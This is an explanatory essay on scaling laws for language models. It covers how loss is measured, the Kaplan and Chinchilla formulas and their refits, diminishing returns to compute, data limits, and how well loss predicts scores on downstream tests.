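# Does scaling compute alone produce useful AI capabilities?

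## What does a scaling law measure?

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that gives a model's error in predicting text as a function of the model's size, the amount of text it trains on, or the computation used in training. Researchers train many small models, record the error of each and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to a model far larger than any they have trained. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues note in *Skaling* (2026) that big AI laboratories project the results of their most expensive training runs this way. The formula contains no term for what people want from these systems, such as working software or a sound answer to a legal question.

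A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or of code). A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. During it, an optimisation algorithm runs through a large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it.

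A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes it as an approximation of the distribution of its training data. It will continue the opening of a recipe as a typical recipe would, and it may follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Post-training covers everything after this stage, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. The scaling laws described here concern pretraining alone.

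### From probabilities to one number

The prediction error has a standard measure, the loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came first, and so on. Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives them these probabilities:

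| Probability of the actual token | −ln p |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |

The right-hand column adds up to 4.61, and dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of 1.15. Half of the total comes from the last token, because the negative logarithm grows steeply as a probability approaches zero. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 3.16, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

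A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. Loss also depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. Tokens averaged 4.3 characters in the paper's web text; a tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each is harder. Two losses are therefore comparable only if the tokenizer and the text are the same, though researchers can correct for different tokenizers by converting the loss into bits per byte of text.

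The average also gives every token the same weight. In a worked calculation, the digit that determines whether the answer is right counts as much as the full stop after it.

### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

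L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words can follow "she opened the door and saw a", and even an ideal predictor would have to spread its probability over them. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. These last two terms make up the reducible loss, which scaling can shrink. If N stays fixed while D grows, only B/D^β shrinks, and the loss approaches E + A/N^α.

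Compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, enters through a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

To make a prediction, a model with N parameters uses each one in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, so training takes about 6N operations per token. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this rule against a detailed count for six models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it accurate to within 10%. Under the rule, training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

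Compute alone does not determine the loss, because the same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, with different results. Minimising the formula while holding 6ND constant gives the best split, at which α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. At that point, moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Any curve of loss against compute depends on a rule for dividing the budget between the two.

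### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the size of models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points. When nothing else was limiting performance, the loss fell as a power of each factor, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Their formulas had no term like E because they saw no sign of the loss levelling off, but they noted that it eventually must, since no model can remove all the unpredictability in language.

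Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that as compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to an apparent contradiction, since loss falls with a larger exponent for data than for model size, which suggests that adding data should help more. But the advice was based on a different fit, of loss against model size and the number of training steps. In that fit, the term for steps shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for size, so the penalty for stopping early soon becomes small and further compute reduces loss more when used for a bigger model. They recommended stopping while the loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters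 and 300 billion training tokens, followed this pattern, as did several of its successors.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First they took the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine levels of compute, trained models of various sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted the formula above to all the final losses. The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

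For the test, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On Wikitext103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75. The researchers advise some caution here, because Chinchilla's larger training set is more likely to include the test text.

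The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours off a published figure, refitted the formula and got different values.

| | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
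| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The last column shows the discrepancy. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods, but the formula fitted to the same experiments recommended 70. This happened because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the original study's lead authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

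The correction matters to anyone who interprets the terms separately. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants (before rounding) and the new ones give similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97. But the reducible part of that loss, which scaling could still remove, is 0.23 with the original constants and only 0.16 with the new ones. Nobody has measured the irreducible loss directly. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve far beyond the last data point to where it flattens out, and a modest change in the fit moves the estimate by about half of the reducible loss.

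Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the two studies' very different advice to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models. The loss measured early in a run was therefore higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that most of Kaplan's models were very small.

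Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested and rejected the explanation that the learning-rate schedule caused the discrepancy. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and found that the best model size grew as C^0.84 on one of their datasets, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had obtained before adjusting for batch size. They then made a series of corrections, each added to the last. Counting the computation in the model's final layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warm-up was so long that small models had barely finished it when they should have stopped training. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the batch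 size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size, without reducing the learning rate during training, the exponent was 0.50, matching Chinchilla's.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a related answer by simulation. It starts from the Chinchilla formula, generates artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, counts parameters without the embeddings as Kaplan's team did, and recovers an exponent close to 0.73. The two explanations differ on how much each cause contributed, but in both, the disagreement came from counting methods and the set-up of small runs, not from any fact about language.

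Researchers are still revising the formula. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, find the Chinchilla form accurate in the middle of a grid of training runs but wrong by several percent at the corners, where a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two reducible terms to an extra exponent, k, which lets size and data interact. On the three largest runs of their own grid, which they held back from the fit, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the largest runs of another group's grid the error only fell from 2.5% to 2.3%. With the original constants, the size and data terms together make up only 12% of Chinchilla's loss, so a 5% error in the total is large relative to the part that scaling affects.

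### What the researchers hold fixed

A scaling law describes what happens when model size (N) and dataset size (D) change and everything else, including the data distribution, architecture and training recipe, stays the same.

The measured loss depends first on the data, because E is a property of the text. Chinchilla's loss is 0.67 bits per byte on a sample of general web pages and 0.34 on computer code from GitHub, since code is more repetitive. A developer who put more code into both the training and the test text could report a lower loss without having a better model. Some features carry over from one kind of text to another. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss there stayed a roughly constant distance above the loss on the training distribution as both fell. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on a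 different web collection and on GitHub code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size. The advice to scale parameters and tokens together therefore seems fairly robust, though the constants are specific to a dataset.

Among transformers, architecture has little effect on loss. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 at constant size, the loss changed by a few percent. Switching to a different type of network had a larger effect. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction depends on words much further back.

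A scaling law depends on the training recipe. Porian and colleagues note that L(N, D) would ideally be the loss of the best possible architecture with N parameters under the best possible training on D tokens, but in practice researchers try one configuration per point, which they or others have tuned beforehand. A better optimiser can lower the loss at the same N and D, and then the old constants no longer apply. Part of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher may have come from its better optimiser.

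There is also no accepted theory from which the formula follows. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called it unclear why the loss should fall as a power law. A scaling "law" is therefore a regularity that has held over many orders of magnitude, and a forecast from it is an extrapolation.

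### From compute to useful work

Scaling compute produces useful AI only if more compute lowers loss, lower loss raises test scores, and models with higher test scores are better at useful work.

Scaling laws describe only the link from compute to loss. This is the best measured of the three links, although how quickly the returns shrink is a separate question. The earlier points about data, architecture and recipe all apply to it.

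From the start, it was unclear whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on relevant language tasks. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that this would be important to find out. They suspected that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as an economy's smooth growth does not show which technologies are behind it. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that even where the trend in the loss is safe to extrapolate, it is unclear how it translates into different behaviour.

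Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher with the same training compute, and it scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. It answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The lower loss did not raise every score, however. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics it scored 32% and Gopher 37%, though a gap of that size in a single subject may well be noise.

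Test scores are also an incomplete measure of usefulness. A useful capability here means the ability to complete work that someone wants done, at a quality and cost that make it worth using. Exam scores are little guide to cost. Chinchilla was four times smaller than Gopher and therefore much cheaper to run, an advantage that Hoffmann and colleagues stressed but that neither the loss nor the MMLU score measures. Multiple-choice questions also don't resemble most jobs. Raschka is impressed by how well the loss still tracks the performance people perceive in new models, but he notes that it measures next-token prediction, not success at solving tasks.

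*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that the loss may keep falling as predictably as the formulas imply and still measure the wrong objective. It attributes the problem to self-supervised learning itself, and holds that a model could keep getting better at predicting text without coming much closer to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

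## How quickly do the returns to compute diminish?

The Chinchilla formula has one exponent for model size and another for data, but none for compute. An exponent for compute follows if every compute budget is split between model size and data to minimize loss.

### The exponent for compute

At the best division, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, and N × D equals C/6. Hoffmann and colleagues solved these two equations for N and D (the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"):

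N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting this N into the size term, A/N^α, gives a quantity that falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Putting D into the data term, B/D^β, gives the same power. Both parts of the reducible loss therefore shrink in step, and along this path the formula simplifies to

L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant that absorbs A, B and the factor of 6.

With the published exponents, γ is (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or 0.154. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,000 times in all.

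Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, and so a γ of 0.178. Ten times the compute then removes 34% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. This is a faster decline than in the original fit, but towards a higher floor. The table applies both sets of constants (the original ones unrounded) to Chinchilla's budget and to larger ones, with compute divided optimally in each case.

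| Training compute | Reducible loss, original | Reducible loss, refit | Total loss, original | Total loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 0.224 | 0.157 | 1.918 | 1.974 |
| 10 times more | 0.157 | 0.104 | 1.850 | 1.921 |
| 100 times more | 0.110 | 0.069 | 1.803 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times more | 0.077 | 0.046 | 1.770 | 1.863 |

The refit has a steeper exponent than the original fit but predicts a smaller drop in loss from the first tenfold increase in compute, 0.053 against 0.067, because less reducible loss remains. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute under the original constants and more than 6,000 times under the refit. Reaching 1.80 would take about 120 times under the original constants, but no amount of compute would be enough under the refit, because its irreducible loss, E, is 1.82. At Chinchilla's scale, the two curves differ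 by only 3%.

### How far the curve can be extrapolated

The two sets of constants differ partly because of the error in the original fit, but the corrected fit is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale. Their fit excluded five runs that used very little text for the size of the model. Including those runs changes E to 1.89, and the new exponents imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 35 times the compute.

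Very different curves can also fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the points that Besiroglu's team had recovered. They fitted the five-constant formula to each set in the usual way, by starting an optimiser from about 3,000 different guesses and keeping the best result. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most and least optimistic curves disagreed about the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Poor optimisation caused some of this disagreement, since the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation doesn't solve the problem, since two fits to artificial data that were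 within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

The loss curve is so flat that small disagreements about loss can correspond to large disagreements about compute. Under the refit, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla's budget lowers total loss by 2.7%.

Extrapolation can still succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi series, reports that the developers' preregistered forecast of the loss of the series' largest model was accurate to within 0.2%. That model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train, 300 times the compute used for the forecast. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% error at that scale corresponds to roughly 10% in compute, so the forecast was very good, though it is one case with one recipe. The advice on how to divide a budget also seems more reliable than forecasts of the remaining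 gain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice after perturbing the original analysis in several ways. The advice depends mainly on the balance between the two exponents, whereas the remaining gain depends on E.

### The scaling paradox

*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, points out that AI developers present these curves as proof that scaling works impressively well, even though the curves show very poor returns.

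Ord's main example is the graph of loss against compute that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes its slope on the page uninformative. The axis values show that the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows by a factor of a million. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but Ord points out that those powers are rarely above 3.

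OpenAI's models show the same thing. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 70 times more at each step. Each was perceptibly better than the one before, but in most areas of life, Ord remarks, people would expect at least that from 70 times the resources. (On the refitted curve, a 70-fold increase with the best division of compute removes a little over half of the reducible loss.)

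The twentieth-power figure exaggerates the problem because it counts the unpredictability of text as model error. Kaplan's law had no floor on the loss. With a floor of E, Ord's accuracy, the reciprocal of total loss, can never exceed 1/E. That limit is 0.55 on the refit, and Chinchilla's accuracy is already 0.51, so even a perfect predictor couldn't double it. If accuracy instead means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute needed grows as somewhere between the 5.6th power of accuracy (refit) and the 6.5th (original), which is much lower but still a terrible rate of return by ordinary standards. A constant floor also makes the curve of total loss bend on logarithmic axes, even if the reducible part follows a power law exactly. The bend Ord notices in Chinchilla's curve therefore need not mean, as he concludes, that returns are even worse than a power law.

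Ord doesn't conclude that developers are wrong to scale. They had a lot of room to spend more, and he thinks a system able to replace a large share of human labour could repay enormous costs. He calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling" but allows that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures. If revenue grew more than proportionally with compute, each additional unit of compute would bring in more money than the last, even as it reduced loss by less.

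That concession matters because equal reductions in loss aren't equally useful. A model far from the floor probably improves mostly by learning things that occur in every paragraph, such as spelling and common phrases. Closer to the floor, more of what remains to be learned is rare. Suppose that one token in a thousand in a text is the result of a calculation, and that a model's probability for the correct result rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while everything else stays the same. The model goes from getting nearly all the calculations wrong to getting nearly all of them right, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022, about 4% of the reduction the refit predicts for the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla's budget.

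Long tasks can also magnify small improvements. Interconnects gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 99.9% of the time, the whole process works 36.8% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it works 90% of the time. But the last of the reducible loss might just as easily come from telephone numbers and the exact wording of obscure web pages, which would be of little use to predict, and the loss figure would be the same.

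### A shrinking lead

If each further fall in loss costs so much more than the last, a developer who outspends everyone else may end up with little to show for it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work this out for two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000. One, the "meek" developer, never spends more. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that does 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and from better methods that stretch each operation by a factor of 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year and the big spender's about 14 times. With γ = 0.155, the gap in loss after t years is

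ΔL = K × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations. The gap is zero at first, since the budgets are equal. It widens while the big spender pulls ahead, and then narrows because both terms are heading for zero. The peak comes after about 3.3 years. Kaplan's smaller exponent delays it to about ten. The table follows from their formula and constants.

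| Years | Ratio of compute | Gap in loss | Ratio of reducible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 52 |

The third column illustrates the argument of Gundlach and colleagues. After ten years the big spender uses 340,000 times as much compute, but its lead is less than half what it was after three. They add that as the gap shrinks, an ideal observer needs more text to tell the two models apart by how well they predict ordinary text. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens for 95% confidence at a gap of 0.20 and more than 200 at a gap of 0.01.

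The last column comes from the same two curves but suggests the opposite. By year 20 the meek model has 52 times as much reducible loss left as its rival. The rival's lead therefore vanishes if the difference in loss is what matters, but grows forever if the ratio is.

Their evidence from real models is mixed, as they acknowledge. On a leaderboard of commercial models, the gap between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply by 2025. When they compared models by parameter count, the gap looked constant or even widening. They also limit the argument to models that learn a fixed distribution of human text. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns. Even on fixed text, they note, a very small difference in loss might accompany a large difference in ability. For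 example, few tokens depend on arithmetic, so a model might get much better at it with little change in its overall loss.

A year later, the same research group made the dependence on the measure precise in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between their scores shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, provided that more compute never lowers it, because both developers approach a limit. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (the proof also requires it to grow in a regular way). The double logarithm is the borderline because the logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to time, which keeps the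 ratio between the two constant, and a second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference.

A small change in what someone wants can determine whether a measure is meek or mighty. If a task requires T correct tokens in a row and each goes wrong independently at a rate equal to the reducible loss R, the chance of success is e^(−RT). This measure is meek because it has a ceiling of 100%. When errors are rare, the failure rate is about R × T, so halving it requires halving R, which takes about 90 times the compute on the original Chinchilla exponents. But the number of nines in a success rate such as 99.9% or 99.99% is a mighty measure, because it grows steadily in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The length of task a model can complete at a fixed success rate is also mighty, and grows roughly as 1/R. On these assumptions, the 52-fold ratio after 20 years would let the richer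 developer's model handle tasks 52 times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues compare this with chess. Engines may keep improving against each other for many more orders of magnitude of compute, but a cheap smartphone already beats every human, so more compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans. They also stress that their results concern the long run. Even on a meek measure, the gap widens at first, and convergence may take a long time.

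The power law alone therefore cannot show whether the returns to compute are good or bad, because each argument also relies on premises that are not part of the law. Ord relies on a premise about what counts as accuracy, and Gundlach and colleagues rely on one about which gaps matter. The calculations for long tasks assume that errors are independent and that a model's error rate on a task tracks its reducible loss on general text.

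### When the text runs out

Every figure so far assumes that the developer can find enough new text to divide compute optimally between model size and data. In the refit, ten times the compute requires about three times the text. If the dataset stops growing, more compute can shrink only the size term. For a model like Chinchilla, the refit gives 0.082 for the size term and 0.075 for the data term. So if the dataset stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remove only a little over half of the reducible loss. If the dataset could grow too, about 49 times the compute would remove half.

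Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. Up to four passes over the data gave almost the same loss as the same amount of new text. Beyond that the value of repetition fell quickly, and by about 40 passes it was close to nothing. To describe this, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

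D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. D′, the equivalent amount of unique data, is about 3.7 times U after four passes (R = 3) and never exceeds about 16 times U, however many more passes are made.

A model that is very large for its dataset begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The original formula misses this, because it implies that a larger model always does better on a fixed dataset. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found this problem with standard recipes in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), then showed that much of the damage is avoidable. They used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by keeping parameters small, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens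 of text, their best combination could eventually reach a loss that the baseline would need about five times as much data to match. That dataset is tiny by commercial standards, and the claim that the saving persists at larger scales is an extrapolation.

How close the limit is depends on how much usable text exists. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and some repetition. They expected developers to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, and sooner if developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

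Hoffmann and colleagues' projections indicate how much compute developers could use effectively with 300 trillion tokens. By their fixed-budget method, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 292 trillion tokens and 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations, almost 900 times the compute that Ord gives for GPT-4. At the fourfold annual growth that he cites, compute would increase that much in about five years. Beyond that point, the best division of compute between model size and data would require more text than exists. The exponent of 0.15 to 0.18 would then no longer describe the returns to additional compute unless developers found another source of data or got more out of the text they had.

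The limit would constrain the largest developers first, which should help smaller ones catch up. But the effect is small in the model of Gundlach and colleagues. When they slowed or stopped the growth in the larger developer's investment after five years, the gap in loss between its models and a smaller developer's hardly changed, because by then further spending was reducing loss very little.

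## Can performance on a task be predicted from the loss?

Developers who can forecast a model's loss still need a way to convert that forecast into a test score. Researchers usually fit two curves. The first is the scaling law, which relates compute to loss. The second relates loss to test score and is fitted to results from small models. To forecast a planned model's score, they use the first curve to predict its loss from its compute, then the second to predict its score from that loss.

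Loss predicts task scores less reliably than compute predicts loss. Training lowers the average loss over all text, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement on the few tokens that make up the answers to a particular test.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed this curve:

Err = ε − a × e^(−bL)

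Err is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, L is its loss on a fixed sample of web text, and ε, a and b are fitted constants. When the loss is very high, a × e^(−bL) is close to zero and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, each further reduction removes more errors than the one before. Returns to compute still diminish eventually, because the loss approaches its irreducible value E and the error levels off at ε − a × e^(−bE). Near that level, the remaining gap in error is proportional to the reducible loss, L − E, so both shrink as the same small power of compute.

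"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" reports results from 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. A few of the smaller models were used to forecast the average error of two larger ones over 17 tests. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on RedPajama, the forecast missed by 0.05% of the measured error, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, far more than the compute-optimal amount, it missed by 3.6%.

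Forecasts for individual tests were much less accurate. The table shows how far the forecasts were off for the three models with 6.9 billion parameters, again as a percentage of the measured error.

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

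ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of school-level science questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible of several continuations of a scene. If a model actually gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was either 54% or 6%. Forecasts of the average are probably so accurate because individual tests deviate from the curve in both directions and the deviations largely cancel.

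The 0.05% error also depends heavily on one model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and took about nine-tenths of the compute behind the forecast. When Gadre and colleagues left it out of the fit, the error rose to 10.6%. They needed much less compute to predict loss, which they forecast to within 0.7% from runs that took about 300 times less compute than the target model. Forecasting test scores therefore seems to require models much closer in size to the target.

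The choice of tests also helped. The 17 tests came from a pool of 46 and included only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten percentage points above chance. MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, did not qualify. Gadre and colleagues report that adding tests with scores near chance doesn't invalidate their result, but the filter favours tasks that tiny models can already do, and people usually pay for a large model because they want it for other tasks.

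Some developers replace the general loss with the loss on the test's own correct answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the two differ because the general loss averages over documents whose losses vary, while the probability of a correct answer depends only on the loss on that answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, list two projects that used task-specific losses: Meta's Llama 3, and the "model ladders" of Bhagia and colleagues, which are series of increasingly large models that take little compute to train. Both projects use compute to predict a loss on the task, then use that loss to predict the score. The task loss is more closely related to the score than the general loss is, but developers must still predict how probabilities convert into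 right and wrong answers, and much of the unpredictability arises in that conversion.

### How often a smooth curve fits

Lourie and colleagues re-examined Gadre's results for all 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). They counted a test as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as converting it to perplexity. They sorted the plots by shape and gave no numerical cut-off, so others might classify borderline cases differently.

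They put the other 28 tests into five groups:

- On tests with inverse scaling, scores get worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic tests change direction along the way.
- Noisy tests improve, but with so much scatter that a fitted line is of little use.
- Trendless tests show no clear relation between score and loss.
- Breakthrough tests follow an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate.

Scores on breakthrough tests also improve as loss falls, so lower loss helps on more than 39% of tests. But a researcher who has seen only the flat part of the S-curve can't tell where the rise will begin or how high it will go.

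The figure also comes from fairly small models. A test that is too hard for models below 7 billion parameters will produce a flat or noisy plot, whatever happens at larger sizes. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, passed Gadre's filter, and Lourie and colleagues still classify it as nonmonotonic in those results.

Commonsense QA then behaved quite differently in another set of experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models with a collection from Magnusson and colleagues, which shared ten of the tests and some of the training text. To put everything on one scale, they measured the loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints (saved stages of training) on C4. Three of the ten tests stand out for their different trends:

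| Test | Gadre's models | Magnusson's models |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | Changes direction | Clean scaling law |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, with a different shape and amount of noise |

Some of the causes are mundane. Gadre's version of Commonsense QA offered fewer answer choices. Magnusson's models spanned too narrow a range of losses to show a trend on BoolQ. The two projects also used different prompts and numbers of worked examples. Lourie and colleagues excluded one more test, SIQA, because the software that Gadre's team used for at least some experiments contained a wrong answer key.

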